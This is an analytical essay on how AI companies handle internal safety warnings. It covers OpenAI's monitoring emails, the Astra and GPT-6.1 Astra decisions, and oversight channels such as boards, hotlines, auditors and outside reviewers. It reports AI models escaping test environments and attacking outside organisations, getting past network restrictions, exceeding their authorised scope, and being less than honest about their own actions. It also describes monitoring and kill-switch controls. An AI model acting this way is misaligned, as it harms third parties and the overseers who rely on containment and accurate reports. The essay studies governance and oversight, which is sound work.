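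Models can grade far more material than 16 employees could, and an executive can have them grade it again to check the result. But the same model would probably repeat its mistakes the second time. A researcher who reviews only the transcripts that the grader flags will also miss any case the grader misses.

A grader might also favour text from its own family of models. Anthropic tested for this by labelling transcripts as coming from Claude or from another model, and found only a small bias towards Claude. thezvi points out that the test would not work if the model could tell who had really written the text. Anthropic could check the grader further by having researchers grade a random sample of the same transcripts without seeing the model's grades, and publishing how often the two disagreed.

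## Warnings that stalled and findings that stopped a release

If executives act on findings they can check and discount the rest, the findings that changed a company's plans in 2026 should mostly be ones executives could check, and the warnings that stalled should mostly be ones they couldn't. Two decisions at OpenAI fit this well. In August the company restricted work on its model Astra after testing its hacking ability, and in September it cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after testing its behaviour. But the best-documented warning that stalled was an email from two employees about poor monitoring, which an executive could probably have checked within days.

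### The emails about monitoring

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman described the emails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, published in the *New York Times* on 29 September 2026. Months earlier, the two employees had told top executives that OpenAI wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

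According to the employees, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and OpenAI added no security measures. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety, and that executives had dismissed these or acted too slowly.

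OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. He did not address these emails in his reported reply.

The journalists saw messages written before the attack, which are better evidence than memories collected after it. But they quote no sentence from the emails, give no dates and don't name the executives who received them. The article also doesn't make clear whether they saw the executives' answers or only heard about them from the employees. Staff told them that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wasn't closely involved. That doesn't show that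 Brockman or Stuckey received the warning. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

OpenAI had already confirmed part of the employees' claim six weeks before the article appeared. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as staff use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The employees were therefore probably right that there was a gap, though OpenAI's statement doesn't show how large it was when they wrote.

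### The restriction on Astra

OpenAI announced the restriction on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

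The company stopped some of the work before it knew whether Astra had reached the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, whereas the employees who sent the emails apparently had to justify a delay.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed who reported the results or who received them. The Safety Advisory Group should have considered them before leadership decided, but the announcement mentions neither the group, whose chair had left in July, nor any executive. The American government is the only recipient outside the company mentioned in the public accounts. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

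Security concerns also contributed to the slowdown. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later attributed its two-week pause in some reinforcement learning to both the July attack and the Astra results. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this would have happened if Astra had scored lower.

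On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. The finding is unusually solid, even for outsiders, because the maintainers can confirm the flaws without trusting OpenAI.

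OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restriction. Because of the finding, the company had delayed the release and limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

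The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* recounts its report in detail, in Greek. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks alone. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that keeps stopping to ask can also be lazy, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

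These results were about what the model tended to do, so OpenAI couldn't readily judge them against its capability thresholds. The company hasn't published the "bar" that Jain mentioned, but it could compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If OpenAI ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, any executive could have seen that the new model was worse.

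Outsiders can't repeat that comparison. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* hadn't identified. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for outsiders than it probably was inside OpenAI.

Jain explained the decision in public, but she may not have made it. The Greek account attributes it only to "the company". The *Times* article attributes it to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, which is a slightly different origin. The researchers may simply have reported the test results, or they may have become uneasy first and then designed tests to check whether they were right. The second sequence would be a success for hardening, unlike the GPT-4o launch, where good metrics outweighed the testers' doubts. The public accounts don't show whether the unease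 or the tests came first.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for what seems to have been its own decision, but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. The objection has some force, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and decided whether the model had met it. If the company had lowered the bar to launch, the public would probably not have known.

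### An earlier pause

OpenAI had also acted on a finding that didn't come from a planned test and had no threshold attached. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes how OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw it fail in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests from what staff had seen, improved its monitoring and restored limited access. All of this happened before 20 July, so the pause probably came before the attack on Hugging Face.

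The episode is evidence that OpenAI didn't ignore everything its formal tests missed. Staff could presumably point to records of what the model had done, which would have made their observations fairly easy to check. The pause also caused little disruption, since it took a tool away from a limited group of employees and didn't delay a launch customers were expecting.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

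On 24 November, Mills described in Axios a disagreement about much larger decisions. More than two dozen people told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and the wider research community were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. Some questioned whether the companies should train new ones at all. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control these models, while others weren't convinced.

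Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Staff who knew the models well feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training, and said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

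"Out of touch" could mean that findings aren't reaching executives, or that executives know about them and weigh them differently. Their public statements suggest they know at least the general worry. Mills reports that Altman promoted his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An executive can agree with that statement without knowing what a particular test found, so the employees may still be right that executives are out of touch with particular findings. We can't tell from either company's reply whether findings reach executives, because neither reply traces a concern from an employee to a decision.

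### The cases side by side

| Question | Emails about monitoring | Pause of long-task model | Restriction on Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the claim be checked? | Yes, by an audit | Probably, from records of use | Largely, by repeating the tests | Yes, inside OpenAI | Only partly |
| Was a threshold attached? | None reported | None reported | Yes, Critical | An unpublished bar | None reported |
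| Who owned the issue? | Unclear | Not disclosed | On paper, the advisory group and leadership | Not disclosed; the head of safety systems explained it | Unclear |
| What would action cost? | Slower tests and later releases | Some staff access | Paused research and a later release | A planned release | Future releases, perhaps all new training |
| Before or after the July attack? | Before | Probably before | After | After | After |
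| What happened? | No new measures, by the employees' account | Pause, then limited access | Delay, then release with limits | No release | Debate continuing in November |

OpenAI's executives could fairly easily check all three findings that the company acted on, while the doubts that remain unresolved rested only on intuition. But the emails rested on more than intuition, so ease of checking is a less convincing explanation for which concerns the company acted on.

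### What an audit would have shown

An executive who received the emails could have asked for a list of every test run in the past week in which a model could use tools, noting whether monitoring was switched on. An engineer could probably have compiled the list in a day or two, and a second engineer could have checked it. A result such as "we monitored 60 of 100 runs" (an invented figure) would have been a hard finding. OpenAI's August statement shows that the true share was below 100%.

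The executives' reported answer also suggests that disbelief wasn't the problem. People who doubt a claim usually ask for evidence or explain why it is wrong. These executives apparently replied that the tests were urgent, which is an argument about the downsides of acting on the claim. Being able to check a finding helps executives decide whether to believe it, but they can believe that monitoring is poor and still put the launch date first.

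The emails may have lacked a trigger, meaning a rule set in advance for what must happen when a certain kind of finding arrives. Astra's test results had one. Once the Critical level was in question, OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards during development, so an executive who carried on as before would have broken a published commitment. But an executive could have agreed with the emails and done nothing without breaking a rule. No published rule set a minimum share of test runs that OpenAI had to monitor, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied to models already released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", as OpenAI put it.

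There may also have been nobody with the job of answering the warning by a certain date and the authority to act on it. The executives who replied had a release schedule to keep. If nobody was responsible for ensuring that monitoring covered every test, the two employees were asking busy people to take on an extra problem.

Outside security researchers had a similar experience with findings that were even easier to check. In July, the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI a way to break into its systems. According to the article in DT Next, Stuckey first called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. His report stalled in OpenAI's official programme for reporting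 flaws until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Pusateri said the company acted immediately on flaws reported by independent researchers, which is hard to reconcile with Wardle's account.

These were ordinary software flaws, and a company may sort through hundreds of such reports, many of them worthless. Still, Wardle's evidence presumably didn't change when he wrote to people he knew, but someone able to act on it had now taken it up.

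After July, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that, as the company described it on 18 August, sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Each team might leave the decision to the others, but the activity is supposed to stop unless they agree that it is safe. By November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI also had a "control room" that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. The same report says that after another model got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

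### The case for checkability

One could reasonably argue that the warning stalled because it was hard to check. The employees claimed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring all its tests and that this was dangerous. An audit would have established only the first claim. The second depended on what the models could do and might try, and OpenAI had underestimated the one that escaped. Executives could have accepted that monitoring was patchy and thought it harmless. On this reading, the danger was the part of the warning that mattered, and it was hard to verify until the attack in July proved it.

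But someone could have tested the second claim too. After the attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in a simulation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the exercise. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. A similar experiment in the spring might have shown executives that unmonitored tests were risky. The right experiment is much easier to think of after an attack, and an earlier model might have behaved better. Still, trying would have taken time and computing power, and an owner could have provided both.

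An owner can therefore make a finding checkable, so ownership and checkability are only partly rival explanations. Triggers also depend on checkability. OpenAI could write a rule about hacking ability because it had tests to measure it, but nobody could write a similar rule about a model that feels wrong. This means checkable findings will tend to have thresholds attached, and it might be hard to separate the effects of checkability and triggers even with many more cases.

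The attack could also explain most of the pattern. Before July, slowing down had an obvious downside, and monitoring gaps had caused no public harm. Afterwards, another incident could have brought new laws or driven away customers, so caution may have looked better for business than speed. Both Astra decisions came in that period. OpenAI had paused the long-task model earlier, without that pressure, but this doesn't show that it would have given up a release. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked, since OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway.

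### How these cases became public

The emails reached the public because someone leaked them after a disaster. As with Challenger, a warning would have drawn little attention if the feared harm had never happened or an executive had quietly heeded it. The other OpenAI cases became public through OpenAI's own announcements.

This selection could make checkability seem decisive even if it had no effect. Suppose a company receives 100 hard findings and 100 soft ones in a year and acts on half of each. It publicises one in five of the hard findings it acted on, because it has test results to show, but only one in fifty of the soft ones. Of the findings it ignored, one in 25 of each kind leaks. The public would then hear of twelve hard findings, including ten the company acted on, and three soft ones, including one it acted on. A reader would conclude that the company was far more likely to act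 on hard findings, although it acted on both kinds equally often.

There are too few cases to correct for this. The emails differ from the two Astra decisions in whether a threshold or bar existed, in timing, and in how the public found out. Either of the first two differences could explain the outcome. All the cases come from one company in one year, except for the Axios report, which also covers Anthropic.

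An auditor could separate these explanations much better using a company's own records. OpenAI has internal channels for reporting safety concerns, so it may already hold a list of warnings that includes those about problems it quietly fixed and those that turned out to be wrong. If someone marked whether each warning was checkable, had an owner and fell under an existing rule, the auditor could compare checkable warnings with and without an owner. The auditor would have to look at warnings from before July separately, since the attack may have changed how executives treated all warnings.

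## Boards, anonymous reports, auditors and outside reviewers

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to top executives, and outsiders learned of the warning only because someone leaked it after an attack. A bypass channel instead takes a finding past the reporter's managers, either to people who can overrule them or to outsiders who can check their work. The channel might be a board of directors, an anonymous reporting line, an internal auditor or an outside reviewer. All of them need someone to supply information, and that person is often the executive the finding was meant to bypass.

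### What OpenAI's directors heard

A board can overrule the chief executive, but the chief executive supplies most of its information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may report only what they think the board wants to hear. If executives leave something out of a briefing, directors will rarely know to ask about it.

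In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later after employees protested. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, sued OpenAI the following year, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial in spring 2026, jurors heard sworn evidence about the period before the dismissal. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports the deposition of Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who had lost confidence in Altman. She said that OpenAI's structure only worked if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors seriously doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

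Some of these doubts concerned safety procedures. Helen Toner, another director at the time, said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board couldn't know how well they worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

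The trial produced a similar account of a later model. In a deposition described in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

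Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. This appears to be the same episode. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance paid by Musk's side, to assume that the allegation was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable view of what directors should tolerate, but it isn't evidence that Altman skipped the review.

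Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Altman was asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he said he believed so, but acknowledged hearing that former associates had called him deceptive. The article includes no reply from him about GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself. Murati criticised Altman but wanted him to stay as chief executive. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the findings of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the previous board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not over concerns about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full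 report.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told the board. The witnesses against him also had reasons to see events as they did. Toner and McCauley had helped to dismiss him. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication to it. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

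Whether Altman meant to mislead anyone is a matter of judgement, and an honest misunderstanding could explain at least some of this. But minutes could show whether the committee approved three changes or one, and the lawyers could say what they had advised. These facts could be checked, but they reached the directors as somebody's summary. If the committee had sent its minutes straight to the board, the directors would not have had to decide how far to trust Altman about the number of changes approved.

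### When a board has to convince others

OpenAI's independent directors asked Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and also a director, to put his concerns about Altman in writing. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent them a 52-page memo with screenshots and didn't send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

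As Sutskever wanted, the memo reached the directors without passing through Altman, its subject, and they dismissed him. But they then had to persuade employees and executives who hadn't seen the evidence. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, partly because she feared the company would collapse, and they never gave one that the staff accepted. Even when a finding convinces a board, the board may still fail to justify its decision to people who can't check the evidence.

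*An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes OpenAI's revised arrangements, which include a safety committee of board members chaired by Zico Kolter, the head of a university machine learning department. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it can delay a release until its concerns are addressed. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on how models behave after release.

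These briefings still come from leadership, so they have the same weakness as before, though directors with Kolter's training are harder to mislead about a test. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with representatives of its safety and security teams. This contact may be the most useful provision for soft findings, because a director can ask a tester what worried her and compare the answer with the briefing. Its usefulness depends on who chooses the representatives and whether their managers sit in, and OpenAI specified neither. The 2025 framework's promise to the committee, "visibility into processes", is vaguer still.

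### The trust's right to ask for a second opinion

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has an advantage over most boards because its members have no financial stake in the company. But they don't work there, so they also depend on what the company tells them. Their briefings were less formal until 29 April 2026, when Anthropic changed its policy to require regular ones. The change also lets the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

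The right to request a review is useful to trustees who suspect that something is wrong but can't judge the science. If a trustee finds an argument about sabotage unconvincing, she and her colleagues can ask someone better qualified to review it, without having to win a debate with Anthropic's researchers. If the reviewer finds a mistake that others can check, the trustees have a hard finding to take to the directors they helped to choose.

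Approving a reviewer is a weaker power than selecting one. The trust can turn down a reviewer who seems too close to Anthropic, but the company may never propose its most persistent critic. The trustees also need a reason to ask for a review. They won't get one from a briefing that leaves out a tester's doubts, but they might from the staff comments that Anthropic must send them with each risk report. Anthropic's log of policy changes, which runs to 26 May, records the new powers but no use of them. METR's review of the company's February risk report began in early March, before the trust had these powers.

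### Who can report anonymously, and about what

Boards and trustees hear mostly from the top of the company. An anonymous reporting line lets someone lower down raise a concern. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking its own safety rules, and a report about the officer could go to a director instead. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded the ways to report. It also added a route for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, and described that route publicly in March.

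The informal route helps people with soft findings, who are often unsure whether they have anything to report. However, the channel is for breaches of policy, and a model can be worrying even if nobody has broken a rule. The officer is also an awkward recipient for some complaints, because he is one of the two people who approve each risk report. An employee who thinks a report overlooked a danger would have to raise it with someone who had already approved the report.

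OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. Its 2025 framework lets any employee use this policy to report a possible breach of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it. The second category is broad enough that a tester could report a summary she thinks misrepresented her results, even if every required document exists.

Part of this has been compulsory in California since January 2026. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report dangers anonymously within the company. An employee can use the process if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The company must update her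 monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most people who test models for danger. It doesn't cover product engineers who happen to notice something, or contractors, though developers use contractors for some red-teaming. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who was uneasy about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would probably not have qualified. Within these limits, employees can report fairly uncertain findings with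 protection, because they need an honest belief, not proof.

The deadlines are long compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI took 27 days to restrict work on Astra, investigate and release it. If a tester had reported a concern about Astra the day after a quarterly update to the directors, the directors might not have read of it until two months after the launch. The act doesn't require the company to delay a release while it investigates, or to agree with the person who raised the concern. That person can also go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company must not punish them for it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office has reviewed. That should give outsiders a first idea of how often staff report externally, but it won't show what happened to reports made only within the company.

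### Why anonymity suits documents better than judgement

If the directors receive a log from an anonymous employee showing that a model attacked a computer outside its test, they can ask an engineer to compare it with the company's records. If the log is genuine, it doesn't matter who sent it. But if the message says only that the model seems to be hiding something, its value depends almost entirely on the sender, who could be the company's best tester or someone who has used the model for an afternoon.

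The invented figures from the GPT-4o case can show how much credibility a report loses when it is anonymous. One model in twenty has a serious fault, and a careful tester objects to 80% of the faulty models but only 5% of the sound ones. If she signs her objection, a reader who knows her record should put the chance of a fault at about 46%. Suppose a colleague objects to just as many faulty models but also to half of the sound ones. If the report is anonymous and the two were equally likely to have tested the model, the chance of a fault is only about 13%. Anonymity protects the careful tester but makes her objection much less credible.

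She may not even have protected herself very well. If only three people have studied how the model answers questions about one kind of virus, a detailed account of her impression will identify her, and a vaguer account will be less convincing. Documents can also identify the sender, since companies can often see who opened a file. But if forty engineers can open a log, it is hard to tell from the log which of them sent it.

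To turn a tester's judgement into something others can check, somebody also has to ask her which answers seemed evasive and what she would try next. An anonymous note doesn't allow that, but a two-way system could let investigators send her questions without knowing her name. California requires monthly updates to the reporter, so a company needs a way to reach her anyway and could use it to ask for details. Alternatively, the reporter could give her name to one trusted person who has no stake in the release. That person could tell the board that the worry comes from an experienced biologist with a good record, without naming her.

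### An auditor who answers to the board

An internal auditor could be that trusted person. In most large companies, the internal audit team checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett uses a common model of risk management that divides responsibility among three groups, called lines. At an AI company, the people who build and release models would be responsible for the risks they create. Risk and safety specialists would support them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors would take no part in this work and would tell the board whether the other two groups were doing it properly.

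Internal audit gives directors a way to judge their own briefings. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. The auditor might conclude, for example, that the method for estimating the risk is flawed. Schuett proposes that auditors look at how a company decides which evaluations to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem biased. They could also receive reports from employees. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model seeks power, and a research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The engineer could go to the auditor, who would take the case to the board without letting sensitive details leave the company.

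At the time, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team, though Schuett was relying on public information. Two years later, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' governance as a whole. Outside testers mostly examined particular abilities or safeguards. A European code of practice that many developers have accepted requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the largest risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The code lets them choose who does the work.

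Gomez and colleagues compare three things that an auditor could examine:

- The model itself, such as whether a test for dangerous abilities reflects real behaviour. This gives the most direct evidence, but it takes scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and becomes outdated quickly.
- The systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work, and its results last longer.
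- Governance, such as who can approve a release and how concerns reach the board. This costs the least and its results last longest, but it doesn't test the model.

The second kind of audit would have covered the OpenAI employees' complaint about monitoring without the employees having to convince anyone first. The third kind could examine the reporting chain. An auditor could take a random sample of findings from testers' notes and check which reached the review body. If one finding in ten were disappearing, a sample of 30 would contain at least one missing finding about 96% of the time, and the auditor could discover this without anyone complaining. But the method would miss findings that nobody wrote down, such as a worry that a tester kept to herself.

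How much an auditor learns also depends on access. Policies and organisation charts are easy to share but show only how things should work. Interviews, incident records and model logs show more but are more sensitive. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit the risk of leaks, such as giving auditors different levels of access or letting them read material only in a controlled room. They favour a mixed team in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists. Outside auditors would look more independent, but a company might hesitate to show them its most sensitive material.

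### Friction and capture

The most obvious objection to internal audit is that it slows down releases. Schuett accepts this and uses GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the company's methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He regards that as good for the public and possibly for OpenAI, because a rushed release can be expensive. Engineers with a deadline are less likely to agree, and they may tell auditors as little as possible, particularly if they could be held responsible for mistakes.

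Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three of them. Continuous auditing would keep the results current but take more of the testers' time. A company could review its governance every year and its monitoring every quarter, and run quick checks of the model only when something has gone wrong.

Capture is the more serious objection. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Managers may control the auditors' budget, delay their requests or suggest that a favourable report would help an auditor's career. Auditors may also come to share the assumptions of the people they work with every day. NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage in this way, and an auditor who worked closely with them might well have done the same. Diane Vaughan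 concluded that nobody broke a rule before the Challenger launch, so an auditor who only checked whether NASA followed its own procedures would probably have found little to object to.

A board can reduce this danger by directly appointing the head of audit, setting her pay and meeting her without executives present. But few people know both auditing and frontier AI. An auditor who can't follow a discussion of elicitation has to rely on explanations from the testers she is checking.

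### What a company allows an outside reviewer to see

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company they review for promotion, but they need its permission to see anything confidential. For METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic shared unpublished material with a small group at METR on 6 March 2026, and the group could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. The material included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up, and the questions from the staff survey. From an earlier review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

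METR used its access to correct Anthropic's count of the survey answers, but it saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with staff. An outside reviewer who relies on documents will mostly see findings that somebody has already written down. Soft findings would be easier to uncover if the reviewer could interview testers privately, without the company choosing which ones.

METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could check the review before publication, mainly to protect sensitive information. METR was free to point out any passage that Anthropic removed, but Anthropic removed nothing. Because the two were still trying out the process, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. It didn't, even though METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. METR wants to limit future checks to sensitive passages and end the general veto.

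The veto was less powerful than it sounds because the terms let METR say publicly, while the work was going on, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, outsiders would have suspected bad news, as buyers in Grossman's model do when they see a box with no label. A company that kept the review itself secret could veto it without raising that suspicion. Even unused, the veto may have led METR to soften its wording, but nothing METR has published suggests that it did, and its criticism was fairly blunt.

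METR shared a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and the review appeared in May, about three months after Anthropic released the model. By then the review could correct the public record and improve the next survey, but it was too late to delay the release. A review that could delay a release would have to start before launch, when the reviewer would have less time and the model might still be changing.

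### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. In principle, embedded evaluators could solve much of the problem with METR's review. They could see a model before its release, hear that a training run had gone strangely, and ask the person who ran it what she thought of it. They would therefore be better placed than any other outsider to receive soft findings.

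Whether outside evaluators can pass on their findings depends on their terms of work. An evaluator who can speak to every tester but must send each conclusion through the company's lawyers has little independence. Evaluators would need a right to go directly to the board, and some right to tell the public or a regulator if the board does nothing. The company should also not be able to end their access because it disliked a report. Even with these protections, they could lose their independence, because they will get to know the people whose work they judge and may hope to work at the company one day. Replacing evaluators every year or so would help, but each new one would have to learn whose hunches to trust.

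Illinois will require audits from 2028. The simplest way for a company to control a reviewer is to refuse review altogether, and a legal requirement prevents that. But it doesn't by itself make the auditor independent or well informed. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, it may prefer one that asks easy questions. Auditors whose conclusions must stand up in a dispute will also tend to concentrate on what they can document. They are likely to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but less likely to report that its best tester was uneasy about the results.

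### More routes, more false alarms

Each extra channel makes it more likely that both real findings and mistaken worries will reach decision-makers. Suppose that 5% of releases have a serious fault, and that a channel raises an alarm about half of the faulty releases and a tenth of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases, one channel would catch 25 of the 50 faulty ones and raise 95 false alarms. Four independent, equally accurate channels would catch about 47 of the 50 but flag about 327 sound releases. The share of flagged releases that had a real fault would fall from about 21% to 13%.

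Catching almost twice as many faults could easily justify investigating about 370 releases instead of 120 if the faults are dangerous. But if a company adds channels without adding investigators, each alarm will get less attention, and directors who have heard many false alarms may stop listening. Schuett mentions a similar problem in ordinary companies, where boards grow tired of reports from several groups that don't coordinate their work.

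The board could wait to act until two channels raise the same alarm. With these figures, it would then have only about 50 false alarms, and about 41% of its alarms would be real. But it would catch 34 of the 50 faulty releases instead of 47, and it would tend to miss those that only one person had noticed. It would be better to start a short investigation after a single alarm and require two to stop a release.

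Agreement between channels can also mislead directors. One worried tester might write to the hotline and raise the same concern with the auditor and an embedded evaluator. The directors would then hear it three times and might think three people had found the problem independently. They could clear this up by asking each source where the concern started, but the hotline's staff can't tell them if the tester reported anonymously.
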